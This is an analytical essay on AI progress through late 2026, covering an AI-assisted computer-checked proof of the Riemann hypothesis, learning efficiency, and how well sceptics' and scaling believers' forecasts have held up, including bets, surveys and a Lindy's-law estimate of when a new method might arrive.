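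On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with internal versions of Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written for Lean, a program that checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. Several independent checkers accepted it, and two tools confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement. Alpöge chose the direction of the work, but by his own account Claude was far ahead of him near the end.

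This was the most famous of many results. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and describes this as unprecedented in the history of science.

The range of problems AI can solve has also widened. In August, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) described answers to the questions of one mathematician, Paul Erdős, as AI's greatest mathematical successes. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of ordinary computation, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples, which a computer can search for by trying many cases.

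A sceptic could still say that the models only recombine known techniques. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called the solutions deeply creative. He also repeated a common saying among mathematicians that each of them has only a few tricks and applies them again and again. If recombining known techniques is enough to solve problems that defeated experts for decades, then being unable to do more is not much of a limit, at least for solving problems that somebody has already stated. Inventing a new concept or noticing that a question is worth asking may be harder, and ARC Prize is aiming its next test at these abilities.

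### How much proofs show about everything else

Mathematics is unusually kind to a system that makes mistakes. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of success and a perfect check picks out the successes, 300 independent attempts give a 95% chance of solving it:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Without the check, there would be no way to tell which of the system's 300 answers were right. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results are a success rate of about 9%. That is an excellent result in mathematics, where a failed proof wastes only computing time, but the same rate would be unacceptable in surgery, where failures harm patients.

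The *ARC-AGI-3* report claims that reasoning models can automate work in any field where the underlying model has enough knowledge and answers can be checked exactly. Programming mostly qualifies, and so does much of computer security, because an attempt to break into a system either works or doesn't. Therapists, diplomats and generals have no such check, get few second chances, and deal with people who change their behaviour in response. The proofs are therefore strong evidence about what AI will do in fields with exact checks, but weaker evidence about other fields.

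Models that find long proofs do more than search, because there are far too many possible proofs for blind search ever to find a long one. A model has to judge which ideas are promising long before any checker can confirm them, and that kind of judgement is also useful without a checker. ARC-AGI-3 adds some evidence from a setting that discourages trial and error, because its scoring penalises repeated attempts and the player has to discover the goal. Leading models did well there too, though in small, orderly worlds where nothing happens until the player moves.

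People, like AI, reason better about what they know, so the difference between them is one of degree. The report overstates it by saying that people's reasoning is not tied to what they know about a field. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people have to decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Usually no more than about one in ten gets it right. About three quarters do when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, and the cards show drinks and ages. The logic is identical, but the second version is familiar.

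### Learning from few examples

Current methods still need far more practice than a person does to build a skill through training. The standard example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II. After studying recordings of human games, it played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* compares this with a professional who plays 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. That is a very generous estimate, and it comes to 23 years of play. On these figures, the person learns more than 2,500 times as fast.

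The essay argues that more data cannot close the gap, since for many skills the data don't exist. For example, there are hardly any transcripts of psychotherapy sessions, because the sessions are private. The essay also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who calculated that scaling up the reinforcement learning of language models by as much again as developers already have would take five times the electricity that the world generates in a year.

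But modern language models start with far more general knowledge than AlphaStar, which had almost none. They can also learn from the text in their prompt, sometimes from only a few examples, without further training. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people. Counting only the moves overstates how efficiently the model learns, since its pretraining covered more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes. Chollet's formula treats that pretraining as a huge stock of priors, which lowers the model's measured intelligence. But the pretraining is already done, so it needn't count against the model in a forecast of what it can do next.

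Training is also becoming more efficient. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network that he trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. Trained on only about a thousand puzzles, it solved 44% of ARC-AGI-1's public test set, well above the winner of the 2020 contest, but only 7% of ARC-AGI-2. Learning a narrow family of puzzles efficiently is still far from learning psychotherapy. No current method can learn a large, unfamiliar skill from little written material and the few years of practice that a person needs.

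### Learning that lasts

A new employee is usually not much use for the first month, but she becomes valuable as she learns details such as which supplier is always late and gets better at the work by doing it. A language model with fixed parameters does not improve in this way, which is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in the cognitive profile by Hendrycks and colleagues.

Simply continuing to train a model on each day's work can erase what it learned earlier. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. Learning the second set of sums overwrote the first, because the network stored both in the same connections. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They can reduce it, for example by mixing old examples in with the new, but no leading developer yet sells a general model that safely rewrites its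 own parameters as it works. Test-time training changes a model's parameters, but normally discards the changes after each puzzle.

Developers have their systems take notes instead. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games without training on them. It tests guesses about the rules in short bursts of moves, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can read later. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, so notes can support at least several hours of learning.

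It is less clear whether they could carry it through a year on the job. Notes work for facts like the late supplier, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as knowing from a customer's tone when to stop selling. A system with thousands of pages of notes also has to find the right one when it needs it. Developers can also train the lessons into the next model, and every copy of that model would benefit from what one copy had learned. The delay could be short, since OpenAI released GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 within three months. But a company's private records may never reach the developer, and what a model learned about one customer may be wrong for the next.

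A model's inability to update its parameters in use has a safety advantage. The model that a hospital runs in June is the one that evaluators tested in January, apart from its notes, which people can read. A system that kept learning could acquire abilities or aims that it did not have when evaluators tested it.

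## How well have sceptics and believers in scaling predicted AI progress?

Marcus counts 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions about 2025 as correct. Todd (2026) concludes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly everybody, including himself, expected too little from AI over the previous 18 months. Both could be right, because they count different kinds of prediction.

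### Rules for keeping score

A forecast is easy to score when it names a date and a criterion that anyone can check. Someone other than the forecaster should do the scoring, and should choose which forecasts to score before knowing how they turned out. Very few AI forecasts meet all these conditions.

Choosing forecasts after their outcomes are known can produce almost any result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts only one of five settled forecasts as correct, but the site collects the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be bold. A collection of the most scornful remarks about AI would make sceptics look just as bad.

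It also matters how difficult the forecasts were. Suppose someone picks 17 unrelated statements about next year that informed people already consider 90% likely. The chance that at least 16 come true is:

0.9¹⁷ + 17 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.48

A score of 16 out of 17 can therefore reflect good judgement or a cautious choice of statements.

The Brier score is a common measure of error in probability forecasts. It equals (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records on world events) gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave 8.6%. AI did it in July 2025, so the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. This is only one question,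 and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions overall. It also reports that individual forecasters did not beat simple algorithms.

Sceptics have claimed that a method will never do something, that something will not happen by a certain date, or that a fault will persist. Believers in scaling have claimed the opposite.

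### Claims that a method will never do something

In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Hubert Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that programs could not yet play even amateur chess. He argued that good players first sense which part of the board matters, and that checking possible moves one by one was a poor substitute. In 1967, an MIT program beat him at chess. Simon and Newell's prediction came true in 1997, 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining some 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus protested that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, which is fair, but he had clearly underestimated how well a computer could play by searching through moves.

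In January 2020, Marcus tested GPT-2 on everyday questions, such as where your clothes are if you left them at the dry cleaner's and have not picked them up. The model did badly, and he took this as evidence against the whole approach. GPT-3, a much larger model of the same type, came out within months and got most of the questions right. Marcus had not said that larger models would keep failing, so a strict judge would not score his claim as right or wrong. But GPT-3's results showed that GPT-2's failures on these questions were mostly not due to a limit of the method.

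Yann LeCun made a more explicit prediction in January 2022. He told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. By 2023, ChatGPT was answering such questions correctly. A model can memorise the answer to a famous question, but current models also answer new versions of it correctly. LeCun was probably right that hardly any text states this fact, but he wrongly assumed that a model could not infer it from text about other things.

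The broader claims are still unresolved. In his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Marcus argued that scaling would not be enough for general intelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2020 that deep learning would be able to do everything. Neither gave a date, so nothing so far could have proved either of them wrong.

### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

In December 2024, Marcus also bet Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress, that AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. They list the tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and a panel of judges whom both accept will decide who wins. The loser will donate to a charity that the winner chooses, with Marcus risking $2,000 and Brundage $20,000.

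At these odds of 10 to 1, Brundage would profit on average only if his chance of winning were above 91% (20,000/22,000). In January 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance of winning.

The judges have not ruled on anything yet. The right-hand column below is an estimate from results published by late 2026.

| Task | Position in late 2026 |
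|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh, summarise it without spoilers or inventions, and explain the characters' motives | Plausible, but no decisive test |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text | Probably met |
| Write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times*, without obvious inventions | Unsettled |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it | Close |
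| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases | Unsettled |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without just joining existing libraries | Close where tests can check the code |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human involvement | Not met |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human involvement | Not met |
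| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | Disputed |
| Convert proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Very probably met |

On the novel, *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of other people's forecasts, judged that AI could perhaps already do this at the end of 2025. A system that can help write a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis should manage the bet's proof task, which requires success on 20 out of 20 papers whose background is already in the proof libraries. On code, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes success with very large programming jobs, but only when the results are easy to check, and "bug-free" is a much higher standard.

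If AI can't write a prize-winning book or screenplay by the end of 2027, Brundage wins only if it can do all eight other tasks. The bet would then probably depend on the discoveries. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a discovery of the highest rank, but Levent Alpöge chose the direction of the work, and there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. The judges would have to decide how much human involvement counts as "little", and whether solving a famous problem counts as shifting a paradigm.

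Other terms favour Brundage. The judges must decide whether a task is feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has tried it. The bet also allows some tailoring of systems to tasks, though not ten completely separate systems.

Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. A score of seven would do little to rule it out, because most people who do intellectual work for a living could not write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus could therefore win the bet even if AI did most office jobs.

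### Sceptics' forecasts with dates

Others agree that some of the predictions Marcus counts as successes for 2025 came true. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of that year, and *2025 in AI predictions* reports that none did. Other items in his summary of the year, such as GPT-5 being "underwhelming", are matters of opinion.

Marcus does not always assess his own predictions reliably. In March 2024, in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, he went through his article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" line by line and called it "right on the money". He wrote that driverless cars still had "no commercial rollout", although Waymo had been selling driverless rides to the public in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since 2023.

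For 2026, Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive that year or in 2027, that household robots would be "all demo and very little product", and that work on world models and hybrid systems would increase. He appears to be right about the robots and the research. Whether he is right about AGI depends on the definition, though no system meets a strict one. He also expected people to remember 2025 as the peak of a bubble. That looks doubtful because, according to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected by December. But revenue can rise while investors lose money, so the prediction is not settled.

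Marcus's worst prediction was about mathematics. Todd reports that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress in the field. Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has the most disciplined prediction record of any sceptic. On 1 January 2018, he published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to mark them every year until 2050. He leaves the original wording unchanged and adds comments beside it. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concludes that the predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

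Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI would appear no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper had already come out. Both predictions were true of language models, but Brooks admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the big thing would be. He also failed to foresee how often SpaceX would fly its Falcon 9 rocket, whose total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years.

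Brooks also judges his own predictions, and has added a verdict called "hemming and hawing" for technology that appears to do what he thought would take longer but secretly relies on people. The category is reasonable, because human help can be hard to see until it falls short. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo cars blocking junctions because too many of them asked remote staff for confirmation at once. But Brooks decides how much human help is enough to withhold credit, and another judge might give the cars more.

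His method explains much of his success. He forecasts how fast companies deploy technology and how fast its effects spread through the economy, and he insists that both happen much more slowly than new research ideas appear. The method is good for predicting household robots, but much less useful for predicting what an AI system will be able to do inside a laboratory.

### Believers' forecasts for 2025

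Many of the boldest forecasts for 2025 failed. *2025 in AI predictions* marks four of them false or probably false. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human. Victor Taelin, a programmer, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, which he defined as an algorithm that proved theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Brundage expected AI capabilities that could cause billions of dollars of damage or hundreds of deaths. The review warns that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect a lot from AI.

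Forecasters who answered a fixed list of questions did much better. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict where things would stand at the end of the year. About half of the questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems, and the rest were about risks and real-world effects such as revenue. Half of the forecasters expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

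| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
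| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good result for a group that outsiders might have expected to exaggerate. Its members' only large error about AI's abilities was to underestimate how good it would be at hacking. Their median revenue forecast was also too low, by nearly half. This was partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure, though Epoch AI thinks a correct one would have raised the median to only about $19 billion.

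In the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the questions than those who expected them later, so it does not show that people with early dates for AGI understand AI better. Someone can also predict next year's test scores well and still be wrong about what those scores imply for the following decade.

### "AI 2027" and its revisions

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a scenario, with numerical estimates, that runs from April 2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The median often falls after the most likely year when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, so reaching 2028 without superintelligence would not by itself show that they had been badly wrong.

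In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as in its scenario (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). At that pace, something expected after ten months would take about fifteen. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% by the middle of 2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June, but its revenue of about $20 billion a year was slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions held up, including that coding agents would save hours or days of work but still make absurd mistakes.

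The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen measurable predictions concerned computing power, so the group averaged within each category before combining the categories. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group also found an error in one of its original graphs. AI's progress on long programming tasks has been 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but 104% of the pace the group's model implied. The group did well to publish all this, though an outside judge would have been better placed to choose between the averages.

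Its members moved their forecasts later during 2025, then moved them earlier again. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. A forecaster at FutureSearch, a rival team that had expected slower progress and found the scenario far-fetched, wrote after a year that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

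METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this puts AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of "AI 2027". Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had put the probability of such a large contribution by then below 4%. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, a forecast too recent to score. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR's estimate concerns only AI research and does not show that progress will carry over to every other field.

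### Forecasts for 2026

In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra published ten predictions about what AI would do that year. She chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas, giving the easier ones about an 80% chance and the harder ones about 20%. Planned Obsolescence (2026), her blog, has her scores as of 13 August:

- **Playing games:** Claude had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours, so she counted the easier task as done. No AI had matched a top player with 50 hours' practice at the card game *Slay the Spire 2*.
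- **Organising events:** It was unclear whether AI could organise a child's birthday party. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.
- **Making films:** AI had made neither a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt nor one good enough for a festival, but both looked possible by December.
- **Designing games:** AI could probably make a simple story game as good as the worst ones on sale, but not an excellent one.
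- **Mathematics:** Several AI systems had perfect scores at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. AI had also proved results worthy of a leading journal, though perhaps without being able to write the paper.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The number of milestones reached, by itself, supports this less strongly. She had given five milestones an 80% chance and five a 20% chance, which implied five successes by the end of the year, or about three by mid-August at a steady rate. By then, AI had clearly reached two and had probably or arguably reached two more. Her main mistake was in mathematics, where AI may have done in seven months what she had given a 20% chance of happening in the whole year.

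Todd found the same pattern among other forecasters. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher score than most of his forecasting panel predicted. The score was 94% by September. Most of the panel expected that by the end of the year AI would complete programming tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time. AI reached that level in April. But the panel was mostly right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

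Todd thinks that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that multiplying their six-month forecasts by one to three would have worked well. The rule also fits a forecast from outside this group. Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, in 2025. None did, but Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, less than eleven months after the deadline. The rule works much less well for Musk's remark about AI being smarter than any human, because the criterion is so vague.

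### Surveys of experts

Median forecasts from experts without a side in the argument have not been stable. In a large 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by a median date of 2060. When the same question was asked in 2023, the median date was 2047. It had moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

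Researchers have also expected particular achievements to come later than they did. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous unsolved problem in mathematics was about 2054, but AI solved one in 2026. A median of 2054 still allows some chance of success by 2026, so one early success does not prove the whole distribution wrong. Still, the median was off by about 28 years on a question in the respondents' own field.

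Superforecasters have been cautious too. In the 2022 tournament, they gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 a panel of experts and superforecasters gave a median date of 2050 for AGI. AGI here meant AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The two forecasts were for different questions, so the gap between 2060 and 2050 doesn't measure a change of mind. But according to *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), the panel did come to expect more impact from AI by 2040 than it had predicted nine months earlier.

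Lee contrasts the panel's definition with the annual *State of AI Report*, whose latest predictions include "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which will make the prediction hard to score. For its other forecasts since 2018, the *State of AI Report* counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% correct, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits.

The record of older forecasts is another reason to distrust timelines. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction. Experts' forecasts looked much like those of non-experts, and like forecasts that had already failed. A date about 20 years away is close enough to interest people, but the forecaster may have retired by the time it arrives. These findings are as much a reason to doubt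 a sceptic's confident forecast of 2045 as a believer's confident forecast of 2030. But they don't show that current forecasts are wrong, because today's forecasters have measurements of progress that nobody had in 1960.

### Faults that persist

Sceptics do best when they predict that a known fault will still be there next year. Marcus has warned for years that language models make things up, and they still do. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, wrongly predicted that developers would largely eliminate the problem by 2025.

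The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one version of this fault with difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions left unanswered)

This rate is how often a model guesses at a question it can't answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

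Suppose two models each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly. A model with a rate of 59% gives wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, while a model with a rate of 4% gives one or two. Marcus is right that the fault persists in some of the best models. But all four are large language models, so the range from 4% to 59% counts against the idea that frequent guessing is built into the method. Developers can evidently train a model to decline questions it can't answer correctly. A low rate doesn't make a model useful, though, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

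In 2016, Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss. Marcus noted in 2022, and again in 2024, that AI had not replaced a single radiologist. But radiologists also talk to doctors and take legal responsibility, so counting them is a poor test of how well AI reads scans.

### Who gets the credit for hybrids?

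The two sides also disagree about whose prediction recent systems confirm. Marcus recommends combining neural networks with symbolic techniques, which he calls neurosymbolic AI. In early 2025, his *Five ways in which the last 3 months* counted the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as a success for this idea because its developers had used a "rule-based reward system" to check answers. He also counted AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won its creators a Nobel Prize. In his 2024 review, he had made a similar claim about systems that look up documents before they answer.

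He deserves some of the credit. He said that developers of language models would need other techniques besides more data and computing power, and reasoning models did need reinforcement learning. In February 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, though that model had been released a year earlier. Much of the progress during that year must have come from something other than bigger training runs.

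DeepSeek is a weak example of a hybrid, though, because the rules marked the model's answers during training and the finished network works without them. A language model that writes a proof and has the program Lean check it is a much better example, since the checker is purely symbolic and is an essential part of the system.

But believers also expected models to use tools, so the same system can count as a success for both sides. All software contains rules, so if any system that contains a rule is neurosymbolic, no AI success can count against Marcus. Believers make their own view just as hard to disprove if they call every new technique an incremental improvement. Marcus concedes that he did not foresee how well OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, would work. A risk assessor can leave open which side deserves credit, because a system that breaks into a power company does the same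 damage whether it is called neurosymbolic or an incremental improvement.

### What each side gets right

| Kind of claim | Sceptics | Believers in scaling |
|---|---|---|
| What a method can ever do | Mostly wrong about specific examples, such as the pushed table; the general claim is open | Mostly right about specific examples; the general claim is open |
| What will happen by a date | Right about AGI by 2025 and household robots; badly wrong about mathematics | Wrong about AGI by 2025; close on benchmarks for 2025, but too cautious about mathematics in 2026 |
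| Whether a fault will persist | Right so far about made-up answers, but not that the fault is unavoidable | Wrong about how soon developers would fix it |

AI improves unevenly, so judging forecasts on a single year mostly reflects whether that year was a fast one. Someone comparing the two sides in December 2025 would have favoured the sceptics, because so many dramatic forecasts had just expired, but by November 2026 the same person would have been more impressed by the believers.

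Sceptics have mainly been right about reliability, physical work and the speed of adoption, while believers have mainly been right about what AI can do on problems with clear answers. Sceptics have the better record for forecasting unemployment or the use of robots in care homes. An assessor forecasting when a laboratory will first have a system that can break into computers or speed up AI research should give more weight to the believers, but add some time to their predicted dates.

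## If a new method is needed, how long might it take?

If the sceptics are right that no amount of scaling will turn current methods into general intelligence, its arrival depends on how long somebody takes to find the missing method. Sceptics' own estimates range from a few years to almost two centuries, so it does not follow that general intelligence is decades away, though many people would conclude that it is.

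### The sceptics' own dates

Despite his doubts about language models, Yann LeCun said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", and could take much longer. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and LeCun said that they did not really disagree.

In 2025, François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks language models will never reach AGI, guessed 5 to 25 years. In 2022, Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029, which leaves the 2030s open. In 2018, Rodney Brooks gave AGI only an even chance of arriving by 2200.

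LeCun and Chollet have both founded companies to develop alternatives to today's language models, which gives them an incentive to be optimistic about how soon an alternative will work. Still, anyone who cites their arguments as grounds for relaxing until 2050 is drawing a conclusion that neither of them draws.

### A rule for waiting times

The blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on "AI 2027", tried to put a number on the wait in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026. He lists the main advances that led to current AI:

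- neural networks, in the 1950s
- the multi-layer perceptron, a network with extra layers between input and output, in 1967
- modern deep learning, in 2010
- the transformer, the network design behind language models, in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback, in 2022
- written reasoning, in 2024

He then asks how much of this researchers would have to replace to reach AGI. LeCun would keep deep learning but drop language models, while Marcus would combine deep learning with something else. So the missing advance might be about as big as the transformer, or as deep learning itself.

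To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. If the last comparable advance was T years ago, the chance of the next one within t years is:

P(next advance within t years) = t / (t + T)

The formula follows from assuming that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances, so the fraction of the gap that has already passed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within t years only if that fraction is greater than T/(t + T), which has probability t/(t + T).

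The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the chance of an equally big advance within three years is 3/(3 + 9), or 25%. Deep learning was 16 years old, so the chance of an advance that big reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to be enough think AGI will take about that long.

### How much the starting point matters

The formula gives very different answers for different advances on the same list:

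| Last comparable advance | T in 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

Alexander also chose the list with hindsight. The transformer first appeared in a paper about machine translation, and few people in 2017 could have known that it would change the field. The next paper of that importance may therefore already be out. LeCun would presumably consider his own JEPA a candidate.

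The list has a 43-year gap, between 1967 and 2010. In 1976, nine years into the gap, the formula would have given a 50% chance of the next advance by 1985, but it did not come until 2010. The formula gives a wait that long a 21% chance (9/43), so this does not refute it, but it shows that the formula leaves a substantial chance of long delays. A different historian might add the training method that became popular in 1986, or the image-recognition networks of 1989, which would shorten both the gaps and the forecast wait.

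A more serious problem is that one advance may not be enough. Learning on the job, learning from few examples and handling the physical world could be three separate problems. If advances as big as the transformer arrive at random, one every nine years on average, the chance of at least one within ten years is 67%, the chance of at least two is 31%, and the chance of at least three is 10%.

A new method would also take time to produce general intelligence after it was published. ChatGPT came out five years after the transformer. Alexander replies that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that they already have the computers they would need for the next method. That is plausible if the next method is another kind of neural network. But a very different method might run badly on chips designed for neural networks, and engineers would have to learn how to make it work at scale.

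He also considers whether new ideas are getting harder to find. He thinks growth in the number of researchers has usually made up for this in other fields, and that the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast. He therefore thinks Lindy's law is more likely to overestimate the wait than underestimate it.

His boldest claim is that needing a new method may not interrupt the trend. If scaling stalls, he expects companies to try the alternatives they already have, find within months one that works, and continue to make progress at the same rate. Written reasoning offers some support for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models. But one success doesn't show that a suitable alternative will always be available, and the researchers of the 1970s had none that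 worked on their computers.

A formula with a single input cannot produce a good forecast, but it does mean that a sceptic who is confident that the wait will last several decades needs a reason to think this gap will be unusually long.

### A method that looks useless until late

Steven Byrnes agrees with the sceptics about language models, but he is more worried than most people who disagree with them. He expects AGI to come from a learning method like the human brain's, which nobody yet understands. In 2025, he guessed that such a method could go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence with 0 to 30 person-years of research, which is at most a year's work for thirty people. He guessed this would take between zero and two years.

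Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple learning method far more powerful than today's. He points out that a human brain can do things no AI system has done, such as founding a company and building it up without help. People have invented farming, science and rockets with brains that have hardly changed since their ancestors lived on the savannah. The brain's design also has to fit into about 25,000 genes, which hold the instructions for the rest of the body too.

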